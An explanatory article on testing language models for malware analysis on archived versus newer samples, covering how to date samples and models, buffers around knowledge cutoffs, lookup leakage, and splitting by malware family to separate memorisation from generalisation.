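# Testing language models on older and newer malware to tell memorisation from generalisation

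## What the test asks and why malware needs it

Malware analysts find out what a suspicious program does, whether it is harmful and which known malware it resembles. They now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of this work. Measuring how well the models do it is difficult because they learn from an enormous amount of public text, including a great deal about malware.

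Suppose an evaluator gives a model the code of a Windows backdoor from 2019, a program that lets an intruder control a machine remotely. The model correctly names the backdoor and lists the commands it accepts. It may have worked this out from the code, or it may have remembered a long report that a security company published that year. The report gave the backdoor's name, its commands and the unusual folder it installs itself in, and it was online for years before the model was trained. The evaluator can't tell from the answer which explanation is right. One remedy is to repeat the test with malware that nobody had seen or described when the training data ended, and compare the two scores.

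Memorisation here means answering from information about the test sample or its family that was in the model's training data. Generalisation means answering correctly about malware when the model had no such information. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends, according to its developer. Archived samples are malware that was public or publicly described before the cutoff, and newer samples are malware first seen and first described after it.

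The backdoor example is invented, but researchers do face this problem. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with a Gemini model, used a main dataset several years older than the model's cutoff. The paper concedes that it cannot rule out the model having seen or even memorised the samples.

### What the model sees and what it must answer

Malware usually reaches an analyst as a binary, the machine code that a processor runs, without its source code. A language model can do little with raw machine code, so other tools first turn the file into something closer to text. A decompiler reconstructs approximate, C-like source code. Another tool extracts readable strings, such as web addresses, file paths and error messages. The analyst can also run the malware in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and give the model the behaviour report, a log of the processes the malware started, the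 files it wrote and the servers it contacted. *LCC-LLM* (2026), a dataset and framework for malware attribution, adds assembly instructions, function-call relationships and traces of calls to the operating system to these inputs.

The simplest task for a language model is to judge whether a program is malicious or benign. A harder task is to name its malware family, a group of samples that analysts judge to share code or authorship, such as the remote-access tool AsyncRAT. An evaluator can also ask the model to describe the program's behaviour, such as how it survives a restart or what it steals. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025) counts family analysis and reverse engineering among the main uses, alongside detection.

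Two numbers describe a set of verdicts. Recall is the share of malware samples that the model detects:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP counts the malware it flags and FN the malware it misses. (The word has nothing to do with memory in this use.) The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags. A model that catches 95 of 100 malicious files and flags 20 of 1,000 harmless ones has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. Both numbers matter, since a model that called every file malicious would reach a recall of 100%.

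*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, uses multiple-choice questions to test models on how malware behaves. Its 609 questions are about reports produced by running public samples of Windows malware in a sandbox. A question can have several right answers, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and nothing else, so random guessing would succeed about 0.6% of the time. The tested models, none of them current now, answered between 23% and 34% of the questions correctly.

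That low range gives some evidence about memorisation. Although the malware was public, no vendor's report contained the answer key, because a language model wrote the questions specifically for the benchmark and human experts then checked and edited them. However, the benchmark has been public since September 2025, so a model with a later cutoff may have trained on the questions as well.

### How knowledge of malware gets into a model

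A model is more likely to have memorised answers from what people write about malware than from the malicious files themselves. Training sets are mostly text, whereas a compiled program is machine code that can change whenever its author rebuilds it. Securelist's *IoC detection experiments with ChatGPT* notes that threat researchers commonly publish their findings in reports, presentations, blog articles and tweets. A vendor's report on a backdoor typically names it and describes its behaviour, which is close to a worked answer to the evaluator's question.

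Detection rules are more compact. A rule in the widely used YARA format lists strings and byte patterns that mark a family, often under a title that names it. Many such rules sit in public code repositories, and *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of pitfalls in security research with language models, points out that many datasets overlap with GitHub, Wikipedia and Reddit, which are common sources of training text. Leaked source code can enter training data the same way. If others repost a malware author's leaked code, a model can learn the original functions, comments included, and later meet a decompiled version of them in a test. A model can also recognise malware from distinctive strings only a few dozen characters long. There seems to be no published count of how much of this material the large training sets contain, so ranking the routes is a matter of judgement.

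It is unclear whether models memorise hashes, the short fingerprints that programs compute from a file's bytes. Vendors publish long lists of them. In an early experiment with ChatGPT, Securelist found that the model did well on common attack tools such as Mimikatz but failed to identify a well-known hash of WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware. This was only one query to a model that is now obsolete, but the result is consistent with how hashes work. A hash contains no clue to the program it came from, so a model could only have learned the pairing by memorising it.

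Check Point Research's *GPT vs Malware Analysis* (2023) says all this material amounts to "a huge latent cheat sheet". Check Point's staff gave GPT-4 highlights from the VirusTotal report on a sample of the GandCrab ransomware (VirusTotal scans files with dozens of antivirus tools). The model picked out the command that deletes Windows backup copies and correctly explained that ransomware often does this to stop victims recovering their files. Textbook knowledge of ransomware would be enough to produce that answer, so it doesn't show whether the model had encountered the sample before.

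Data leakage is the broader term for test samples, their labels or descriptions of them appearing in the model's training data or in sources it can look up. Lookups matter once the model has tools. In the same exercise, GPT-4 proposed searching for the file's hash on threat-intelligence sites as the first step in identifying it. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), written by one of the company's analysts, reports that models with access to VirusTotal results tended to base their verdicts mostly on the scanners. A model's knowledge cutoff, whether old or recent, doesn't prevent this.

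### One sample or the whole family

A case from 2026 shows how far memory of one sample and knowledge of its family can come apart. The security company Acronis had published a report on LOTUSLITE, a Windows backdoor, with a list of hashes and other identifying details. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes what happened when the company's malware-classification agent, Project Ire, which runs on a language model, examined a variant whose hash was missing from that list. On 28 May, one of 72 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file. Almost every surface detail differed from the published specimen:

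| Detail | Specimen in Acronis's report | Microsoft's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Install folder | C:\ProgramData\Technology360NB\ | C:\ProgramData\SmartPrint\ |
| Installed program | DataTechnology.exe | SmartPrintScreen.exe |
| Registry value that restarts it at logon | Lite360 | DadaBank |
| Fixed number marking its network messages | 0x8899AABB | 0xB2EBCFDF |

Memorising the middle column would not help a model here, but the underlying behaviour was the same. Both samples use a harmless-looking program to load a malicious library, communicate through a custom protocol over an encrypted web connection, and disguise their traffic as that of Google and Microsoft services. A model that had learned the gist of Acronis's report would have had a pattern to compare with the new code.

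Ire classified the sample as malicious and described it function by function, but never named LOTUSLITE. Microsoft's staff made the match by comparing the two reports. Ire seems to have worked from the code, but the evidence doesn't settle this. The model inside the agent could have used knowledge of the malware family without naming it, and Microsoft's post doesn't give the model's knowledge cutoff. The sample also contained a readable string, "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which names the hacking group that Acronis suspected. Microsoft warns that a string like this can bias a language model's verdict.

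Whether knowledge of malware families counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. An analyst with a queue of files wants a tool trained on every threat report. The G DATA analyst lists breadth of knowledge among the models' strengths, because the models supplied context that the analyst would not have thought to look up. No one can give a family the name vendors use without having seen that name before, so an evaluator who scores models on family names has to either expect some prior knowledge or put reference material in the prompt.

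The same knowledge spoils the measurement for other purposes. A company deciding whether to rely on a model against next year's malware needs to know how it performs on families that nobody has written up yet. So does a researcher measuring reverse engineering, the skill of recovering what a program does from its binary. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that tests of this skill are unusually easy to contaminate. In many security tasks, prior knowledge distorts the result only if the model has seen the specific flaw or patch. In reverse engineering, even a rough idea of what the program is helps the model interpret everything in it, so the model can skip much of the work.

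They tested this with compression programs. One was gzip, whose code is all over the web, with about 200 lines changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all eight builds of it in around ten minutes, at $2 to $3 a build. On a compressor of realistic size that the team had written from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight builds and GPT-5.5 solved three, taking about an hour and a half and $24 to $31 each time. The two programs also differ in design, so the gap can't be attributed to recognition alone. Familiarity isn't the only thing that affects difficulty, because both models also solved every build of a compressor of about 1,100 lines that had never been public, and found it roughly as easy as the much larger modified gzip.

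Testing models on private programs avoids the memorisation problem without comparing dates, and Spence and colleagues built their whole benchmark this way. It took more than 5,000 hours of expert work for 19 programs, four of them synthetic malware. Real malware arrives every day with a date attached, and evaluators don't have to write it, which is much of the appeal of sorting it by time.

### Splitting by date before language models

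Malware researchers split their data by date well before they had language models to test, but their reason then was that malware changes over time. Malware authors rewrite their code to escape detection, new families replace old ones, and harmless software changes too. When such changes make a detector built on old data less accurate, they are called concept drift. A detector trained on files from 2014 will usually do worse on files from 2016, even if no test data leaked into its training data.

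Ten-fold cross-validation, the standard way of testing, hid this. The experimenter shuffles all the samples, splits them into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats until each part has been tested on. Files from 2016 end up in the training set for a test on files from 2014. Worse, the training set contains members of nearly every family in the test set, and a single variant may be enough for the detector to identify many others.

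Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three constraints for a fair test:

- Every object in the training set must be strictly older than every object in the test set: time(training) < time(test), for all pairs.
- Within each slice of the test period, malware and benign software must come from the same window of time. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the system functions they call, and look as though it were detecting malware.
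- The proportion of malware in the test set must be close to the proportion in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

They applied the constraints to 129,728 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They tested two published detectors. Drebin draws a linear boundary between good and bad apps using features such as requested permissions, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls system functions. The team measured both by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged files that are malware) and runs from 0 to 1.

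Under cross-validation Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. Trained on 2014 alone and tested on the two following years, Drebin fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid to 0.32. The third constraint turned out to matter as much as the first. When the team filled both training and test sets with 90% malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 under cross-validation and 0.96 with the dates in proper order, so an unrealistic mixture had hidden the entire decline. (They also proposed a single figure for such decline, the area under the score's curve over time.)

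Performance falls faster on some kinds of file than on others. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 Android apps over five years and added case studies of Windows programs and PDF files, where they found less pronounced drift. The Android figures are therefore a poor guide to how much performance a Windows detector is likely to lose in a year or two.

### Why the same split fails for a pretrained model

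Drebin learned only from the 2014 apps that the experimenters chose for training, so leaving out the 2015 apps kept knowledge of them out of the detector. A language model, however, has already been trained before the experimenters get it, on text that may extend many years past their chosen split date.

An experimenter could use the same Android data to test a model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Showing the model examples from 2014 and testing it on apps from 2015 and 2016 would satisfy the first constraint, but the model may already have trained on eight or nine years of reports, rules and forum posts about the test malware. Every test sample must therefore be later than both the experimenter's training data and the model's knowledge cutoff. Even then, a sample from last week can belong to a family that vendors described years ago.

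Experimenters often cannot check what the model has seen. Evertz and colleagues note that many developers no longer disclose their training data in any detail, and they judged leakage present or likely in 47 of the 72 security papers they reviewed. Testing on malware from after the training cutoff also raises the problem documented in *TESSERACT*, that newer malware differs from archived malware in ways unrelated to training data. A lower score on newer malware could therefore mean that the model can no longer rely on memorised samples or that the new samples are harder.

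The idea of using the cutoff as the dividing line came from research on programming problems. In March 2023 the machine-learning researcher Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, but none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed such informal checks with a systematic study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They treated the cutoff as a natural experiment, in which a problem's publication date, rather than a researcher's choice, determines whether a model has probably seen it.

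Besides looking for a drop in scores after the training cutoff of September 2021, Roberts and colleagues counted each problem's mentions on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often it appeared in a model's training data. They then tested whether that count predicted success after controlling for difficulty. For the 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of GPT-4 passing a test case. For the 1,378 later problems, the count did not predict success (odds ratio 1.000, 95% interval 0.986 to 1.014). On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, the increase in odds before the cutoff was 47.8%, and the models solved none of the seventy or so later puzzles. A change in difficulty alone would explain lower scores on later problems, but would not so easily explain why popularity on GitHub stopped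 predicting success. Roberts and colleagues add that some other factor could still explain both exposure and success, and that GPT-4's developer had acknowledged a small amount of training data from after the cutoff.

Later work has made a drop in scores after the training cutoff look like a less dependable sign of memorisation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study of coding tasks in which scores could rise on material from after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that the wording of the questions can determine whether a drop appears. They had a language model transform the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which earlier researchers had seen a clear decline after the cutoff, and the decline effectively disappeared. The same could happen with malware benchmarks, especially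 those such as CyberSOCEval that use questions a language model wrote from sandbox reports. On such questions, a model might score about the same on samples from before and after the cutoff even if it had trained on everything written about the older ones.

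## Dating the samples and the model

To sort malware into archived and newer samples, an evaluator needs a date for each sample and a date for the model. A single Windows program can have a build date in 2019, a first upload to VirusTotal in 2023 and a first public report in 2026, and whether it counts as archived or newer depends on which date the evaluator uses. A language model also has several dates, and its developer may publish only one of them.

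### The dates a sample carries

Build tools for Windows programs normally write the build time into the file's header. This compile timestamp is the easiest date to get, because anyone who has the file can read it. But malware authors can change it without affecting how the program runs, and some build tools write a fixed or meaningless value. Android apps have a similar field. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) decided against using it in *LAMD*, a system in which a language model judges Android apps, because some of the dates are altered or random.

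The first-seen date is when a sample first reached a scanning service or repository such as VirusTotal or MalwareBazaar. The service records the date, so the malware's author can't backdate it, and it proves that the file existed by then. However, the file may have circulated for months or years before anyone uploaded it. Old code also gets a new first-seen date if an author changes a few bytes, because VirusTotal treats the result as a new file.

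Datasets usually come with a collection date, often a single date or range for thousands of files. It can be late for the same reason as a first-seen date, and it is coarser, so the first-seen date is the better guide where both are available. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) describes a malware detector that compares pieces of code with the help of a language model. Some of its samples came from a batch collected between January 2021 and December 2024, but Karbab sorted them by their first-seen dates.

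The date of the first public report bears most directly on memorisation. It is also the hardest to establish, since nobody keeps a register of such reports. The evaluator has to search for the file's hash, every name vendors have given the family and distinctive strings from the code. These searches can easily miss a conference talk, a post in another language or a deleted tweet. The evaluator should look for both the first report on the sample and the first on its family, because a model can draw on either.

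| Date | Where it comes from | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Compile timestamp | The file's header | In either direction, because the author can change it |
| First-seen date | A scanning service or repository | Late, if the file circulated before anyone uploaded it |
| Collection date | The dataset's documentation | Late, and often the same for a whole batch |
| First public report | A search for hashes, names and strings | Late, if the search missed an earlier report |

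All of these dates except the compile timestamp tend to make malware look newer than it is. When older samples are wrongly counted as newer, the model has more chances to answer from memory. This raises its score on the newer samples and narrows the gap that the evaluator is looking for.

### How far the records can be off

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *EXE-Bench* while comparing 30 conventional detectors of Windows malware. They had trained the detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and needed later files to measure concept drift. For these they used Speakeasy, a dataset of 125,921 programs whose author gave collection dates of January and April 2022. They looked the files up on VirusTotal to find out when each program had first appeared.

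Only 33% of the programs were on VirusTotal, and only 7% of those had a "first seen" date, or about 2% of the dataset. Every VirusTotal report also contains a first submission date, so the team tried that instead. For 45% of the samples they considered, the submission date was later than the stated collection date. If the collection dates are right, these programs existed before they were submitted, so their submission dates are too late.

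An evaluator who sorted the Speakeasy files by submission date to test a model with a mid-2022 cutoff would have counted some as newer, although a researcher had already collected them before the cutoff. The harm from this error depends on what was public in the meantime. A file that circulates without anyone writing about it gives a model little to memorise, but a published dataset may already give its hash and a malware label.

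Ponte and colleagues dated the samples by their compile timestamps. They threw out dates in the distant past or the future and grouped the rest into ten four-month periods, from January 2019 to April 2022. This is reasonable for studying drift, where a few misdated files have little effect on the overall trend. It is less suitable for studying memorisation, because the filter removes only obviously wrong dates and would miss a timestamp that a malware author had set back by two years. Even a correct timestamp doesn't show when anyone first wrote about the program.

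### An old program with a recent description

The sabotage program fast16 shows how little the age of the code can matter. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), the report that first described it, gives compile timestamps from July and August 2005 for its two main files. Other evidence supports the early date, since the driver that does the damage can't run on Windows 7 or later and the software it seems to target dates from the mid-2000s. The program altered high-precision engineering software as the computer loaded it, so that calculations came out slightly wrong. It also spread across the local network, so repeating a calculation on a second machine would probably give the same wrong answer.

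The Hacker News (2026) covered the discovery in April 2026, more than twenty years after the build date. (The SentinelLABS report now has an update date of 7 May at the top, so an evaluator who simply copied that date would get the wrong month.)

Traces of the program had surfaced before then. Someone uploaded its main file to VirusTotal nearly a decade ago, and a single scanner flagged it as malicious, with limited confidence. The name fast16 also appeared in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency. One of the leaked files listed driver names to help the agency's operators identify whose software they had found on a machine. The instruction next to fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

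Although fast16 is old, a model with a cutoff of January 2026 would therefore have had very little to memorise about it. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is at least five years younger, but researchers have written books about it. Sorting samples by the age of their code would class fast16 as more familiar than Stuxnet.

Fast16 still doesn't count as a newer sample for such a model, because the file was public before the cutoff. The main file contains the string "fast16" in a leftover path from the developers' computer, and SentinelLABS used this string to connect the file to the 2017 leak. A model that remembered the name from the leaked list could make the same connection. Fast16 is also a poor archived sample, because nobody had published an answer to memorise before April 2026. The safest course is to leave such cases out of both groups.

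### The dates a model carries

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff date for a model. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives that model's cutoff as 16 February 2026. eWeek's *GPT-5.6 Rumors* (2026) notes that the company's documentation gave 1 December 2025 for the earlier GPT-5.5. Such exact dates can suggest more precision than they have, because a developer may mean either the date of the last document in the training data or the date up to which it considers the model's knowledge reliable. If the developer gives both dates, the evaluator should take archived samples from before the earlier one and newer samples from after the later one.

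A model's knowledge also ends at different dates for different subjects. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date when a model's knowledge of a particular source or topic ends. They estimated it by giving models successive versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and finding which version each model predicted best. The effective cutoff often differed from the stated cutoff, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old material.

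The effective cutoff for malware could easily be earlier than the stated one. A report on a new backdoor appears first on one vendor's blog, and other sites take months to summarise it, copy its detection rules and mention the family in later reports. The training data for a model with a January cutoff may contain only one copy of a December report, or none. If the evaluator classes that backdoor as an archived sample, the model may fail on it because there was little or nothing to memorise. This lowers the archived score and so, like a misdated newer sample, makes memorisation harder to detect.

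Training can also continue after the stated cutoff. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then on example answers, human ratings and practice tasks, and the stated cutoff may not cover this later material. A little of it may date from after the cutoff, as with GPT-4. For newer models there is plenty of time for this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is dated 26 June, 130 days after the model's cutoff, and mentions several weeks of work on finding weaknesses and hardening the safeguards against real attacks. The first report on fast16 came out during those 130 days. The stated cutoff doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained the model on that report, though there is no sign that it did.

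A model's release date is its firmest date, because the model can't have learned from text published after its training ended. This holds only if the model stays the same, and companies that offer models over the internet can replace one version with another under the same name. OpenAI, for example, accepts "gpt-5.6" as an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose default version has no date in its name either. If a company switched an alias to a later model halfway through a test, the scores on the archived and newer samples could come from different models without the evaluator noticing. It is best to choose a fixed version where the developer offers one, record its full name and the date of each run, and run both groups of samples close together. A downloadable model avoids the problem because the evaluator can keep the files.

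### Leaving a buffer

Because the cutoff is uncertain, evaluators can exclude samples from a buffer period after it. The model's release date is a natural end point for this period. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would exclude malware first seen or first described between 16 February and 26 June 2026. The buffer allows for training data later than the cutoff, and it also removes many files that were already circulating before the cutoff but were first uploaded just after it.

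A smaller gap before the cutoff is also useful, because the model may have seen little about the final months before that date. Three months seems a sensible minimum for widely covered malware, and obscure families may need longer.

A buffer leaves evaluators with fewer samples and a longer wait. An evaluator testing a model in the week of its release will have almost no newer malware to use. Labels also take time to settle. Qian and colleagues treated an app as malicious if more than four of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it, and they chose apps from before 2024 because such labels generally become stable only after about a year. A model is less likely to have memorised a very recent sample, but the sample's label is also less certain.

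### Looking things up during the test

The split between older and newer malware can fail if the model gets the answer during the test. If a vendor described a piece of malware in August, a model that can search the web or look up hashes in November may find the answer. Even a model without tools can see the answer if the evaluator's prompt includes a sandbox report with the scanners' verdicts.

SentinelLABS took precautions against this when it used fast16 to test language models. It published the results on 22 July 2026, three months after its own report on the program. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of SentinelLABS's article, describes the set-up. Each model worked with a professional disassembler in an isolated workspace with no outgoing network connection. The models received the public reports on fast16 only at the sixth of eight stages, when they had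 to check those reports against their own findings.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of its three runs, whereas GPT-5.5 never got past the first. Both models' stated cutoffs predate the first report on fast16. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes also suggests that it wasn't simply reciting that report. In one run it noticed that fast16's rules also matched two unrelated engineering programs, and proposed that fast16 might be a general compatibility component instead of a sabotage tool. It dropped the idea after checking whether the matches would meaningfully change those programs. A model that had memorised SentinelLABS's conclusion would have had less reason to make this mistake. However, the evidence is limited because there were only a few runs, the researchers supplied the suspected target software from the second stage on, and they intervened at important points.

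Retrieval systems, which search a stored collection of documents or code and use what they find to reach an answer, need a date limit on that collection. If it contains the test samples or reports about them, the system can look them up whatever the model's cutoff. Karbab allowed only samples first seen before June 2022 into AsmRAG's collection and tested on samples first seen from June 2023. AsmRAG can also add newly confirmed malware to the collection as analysts use the system. An evaluator would have to switch this off during a test, or the earlier test samples would help with the later ones.

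Blocking the network is more reliable than telling the model not to search. If the model needs some online tools, the evaluator can log every request and discard any answer that followed a lookup of the sample. A company that wants to test a complete product can leave its search tools on, but the resulting score can't separate memorisation from generalisation.

### Stable scores from before the cutoff

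Several studies of language models report that their detectors hold up well over time, and it's tempting to read this as evidence against memorisation. But a stable score can only count as such evidence if some of the test period lies after the model's cutoff. The dates of three studies show how rarely this is so:

| Study | Test period | Model that determines the score | Its knowledge cutoff | Samples after the cutoff |
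|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 2017 to 2021 | Gemini 3 Pro, for the final verdict | January 2025 | None |
| Karbab | June 2023 to December 2024 | Qwen3-Embedding | Not established | Unknown |
| Qian and colleagues, main test | May 2020 to December 2023 | GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | At most those from the last two months |
| Qian and colleagues, extra test | November and December 2023 | GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | All 60 |

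Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) built *MARD*, a system in which language models direct ordinary code-analysis tools and then judge whether an Android app is malicious. They grouped their test apps by the year each first appeared. MARD's F1 score stayed above 84% in every year from 2017 to 2021, and its recall between 82% and 89%. The conventional detectors they compared it with did much worse. The recall of one, DroidEvolver, fell from 78% in 2018 to 8% in 2021. A stronger one, which keeps learning from newly labelled apps, had an F1 of about 90% up to 2019 but only 71% in 2021. Zeng and colleagues conclude that MARD is "profoundly immune to temporal aging".

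The conventional detectors' decline is good evidence of drift. MARD's steady scores show that drift hardly affected it, but not why. Google gives January 2025 as the training cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, which made the final decisions, so even the latest apps in the test were about three years old by then. Vendors had had years to describe malware from 2021 as well as from 2017. MARD's scores could have stayed steady because the model reasoned about every app or because it had memorised threat reports covering all five years.

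The comparison between the detectors is also uneven, because only MARD used a model trained on text from years after the test period. As a memorisation test, MARD's curve compares archived samples with other archived samples.

AsmRAG's case is less clear. The system splits a program into functions and uses a language model, Qwen3-Embedding, to turn the machine instructions of each function into a list of numbers, such that similar code gets similar numbers. It then looks for the closest matches in its collection of malicious and harmless code, and calls the program malicious if enough of its functions resemble known malware. Karbab divided the test samples into four groups by first-seen date and measured F1 on each:

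| Detector | June to September 2023 | October 2023 to January 2024 | February to May 2024 | June to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsmRAG | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| EMBER, which uses hand-picked file features | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.905 |
| ResNeXt+, which treats the file as an image | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.898 |

All three detectors got worse, and AsmRAG declined the least. Here too, the split by date measures drift. It separates the test samples from the collection that AsmRAG searches, but not from whatever Qwen3-Embedding saw in training. That model came out in June 2025, six months after the test period ended, and it seems to have no published cutoff, so the test period may lie entirely before the cutoff or extend past it. The system also uses a second model, gpt-oss-20b, but mainly to write explanations for analysts, so its cutoff doesn't affect these scores.

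AsmRAG has less opportunity than a chatbot to benefit from memorised threat reports, because Qwen3-Embedding doesn't have to name or describe anything. A bigger concern is that the later samples may not contain new malicious code. All 17 families in the test are also in AsmRAG's collection, and several of them, including Sality, Neshta and Parite, are viruses that insert themselves into other programs. Each program they infect becomes a new file, with a recent first-seen date but malicious code that may be more than a decade old. The small decline from 0.968 to 0.951 is therefore weak evidence of how the system would do on families that nobody had seen before.

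Qian and colleagues came closest to the right comparison. Their main test used three sets of about 3,000 Android apps each, ordered by date. LAMD's F1 was 90.2% on each of the first two sets and 89.9% on the third, while that of Drebin, the linear detector from the *TESSERACT* experiments, fell from 81.3% to 61.6%. Almost all of these apps appeared before October 2023, the cutoff of LAMD's underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, so the main test has the same limitation as MARD's.

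Unlike the other two studies, however, theirs included a separate test on apps from after the cutoff. It used 60 apps from November and December 2023 and gave an F1 of 85.7%. Only seven of the 60 were malicious, and LAMD caught six of them and wrongly flagged one harmless app:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN) = 12 / (12 + 1 + 1) = 85.7%

where FP counts harmless apps wrongly flagged. If LAMD had caught the seventh malicious app as well, its F1 would have been 93.3%, better than on any of the main sets. If it had missed one more, the figure would have been 76.9%. A single app could thus have turned the result into apparent evidence either for or against memorisation.

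There was also no buffer. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, so the model could in principle have learned something about these apps in later training. The idea was sound, but the test needed many more malicious apps from a later period. *Trident*, which uses samples from 2026, is a more substantial attempt at the same comparison.

### Sorting six samples

In an invented example, a developer releases a model on 15 June 2026 with a stated cutoff of 31 January 2026. An evaluator tests it in November 2026 without network access. The evaluator counts a sample as archived only if it was publicly described before November 2025, which leaves a gap of three months before the cutoff. A sample counts as newer only if both it and its family were first seen and first described after the model's release.

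| Sample | Compile timestamp | First seen | First public description | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | May 2026 | March 2023 | Vendor report, June 2023 | Archived |
| B | 2008 | 2016 | Vendor report, August 2026 | Excluded |
| C | March 2026 | March 2026 | Vendor report, July 2026 | Excluded |
| D | 2019 | August 2026 | Vendor report on a new family, September 2026 | Newer |
| E | July 2026 | July 2026 | Sample in August 2026, family in 2022 | Excluded |
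| F | February 2024 | July 2026 | Malware label in a public dataset, June 2024 | Archived |

Sample A's timestamp must be false, because VirusTotal had the file three years before that date. The vendor's 2023 report puts the sample in the archived group. An evaluator who relied on Sample F's first-seen date would have classed it as newer, but its hash and label were already public in the dataset two years earlier.

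Sample B is in the same position as fast16. It was public long before the cutoff, but no information about it was available until August 2026. Sample C first appeared during the buffer period, so its label could have entered the training data in the last months of training, even though the full report came later.

Sample D counts as newer despite its old timestamp. Its author may have falsified the date or really written the program in 2019, but either way the model could not have been trained on published information about it. Sample E is a new file from a family that vendors had been describing for four years. The evaluator could still use it in a separate group to test how well the model handles new variants of malware it may have been trained on.

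## Choosing old and new samples that can be compared

Once every sample has a date, the evaluator has to choose a set of archived samples and a set of newer ones whose scores can be compared, which means the sets should differ in as little as possible besides date. Sets split by date alone would probably differ in much else. One might contain more ransomware, or more files whose code the decompiler can't read, and either difference could change the score as much as memorisation does.

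### Most new files belong to old families

Most of the malware that turns up in a given month is a new version of something vendors already know. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, gives figures for this. The team behind it trained a detector on MalwareBazaar samples from 2024, drew two test sets from 2025, and counted how many of the test families were already in the training data:

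| Test set | Families with a name | Also in the 2024 data | Share of families | Share of labelled samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66 | 49 | 74.2% | 97.1% |
| Second | 65 | 47 | 72.3% | 95.0% |

New families made up about a quarter of the families but only 3% to 5% of the samples. The true share of samples may be somewhat higher, because the count leaves out the 14% of samples that had no family label, which would include any from families that nobody has named yet. The test sets also contained only files that the detector already flagged as malware, which may have favoured familiar families. But a language model has been trained on text about far more families than one training set contains, so some of the 17 or 18 new families would not be new to it.

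Such a small share can hide a large weakness. Suppose a model detects 95% of new files from old families but only 60% of files from new families. If new families supply 5% of the newer samples, recall on the whole set is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

The model does 35 points worse on new families, yet its overall recall is less than two points below 95%. An evaluator who reported only one figure for newer samples would almost certainly miss this difference.

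### Sorting by family as well as date

The remedy is to sort the samples by family too. A family counts as old if someone publicly described it before the model's knowledge cutoff, and as new if the first description came after the model's release. This gives four cells:

| | Archived sample | Newer sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Old family** | The model may know both the file and its family | The model may know the family but not the file |
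| **New family** | The file was public, but nobody had described it or its family | The model can know neither |

Comparing the two cells for old families tests whether the model has memorised particular files. Both cells contain the same families, so if the model does worse on the newer samples, it may have been relying on reports about the archived ones. The drop may also be due to changes in the families between the older and newer samples.

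Comparing old and new families among the newer samples tests knowledge of families. These samples date from the same period, so a lower score on new families suggests that the model was using what it had read about the old ones, unless the new families are harder. Only newer samples from new families test generalisation in the strict sense, and they are the hardest to find.

Archived samples from new families, such as fast16, are too few to give a useful score, so the evaluator can leave them out.

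In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested known and new families separately, but with conventional classifiers instead of language models. Their dataset contains 8,172 Android samples from 187 families, with family names taken from vendors' technical reports. They trained two classifiers, AndMFC and Meta-MAMC, on all samples from before a chosen year and tested them on later ones.

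For known families, they could measure accuracy, the share of samples the classifier named correctly. Accuracy can't be used for new families, because the right name isn't among the classifier's possible answers, so they measured how well the classifier kept members of the same family together, whatever it called them. This score, the adjusted mutual information, is about 0% for random grouping and 100% for perfect grouping.

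| Split year | Later samples of known families | Accuracy, AndMFC | Accuracy, Meta-MAMC | Grouping, AndMFC | Later samples of new families | Grouping, AndMFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 791 | 10.4% | 8.2% | 46.7% | 2,896 | 62.1% |
| 2021 | 2,163 | 16.2% | 11.3% | 56.4% | 885 | 65.1% |
| 2022 | 1,861 | 26.4% | 32.7% | 65.2% | 546 | 61.2% |

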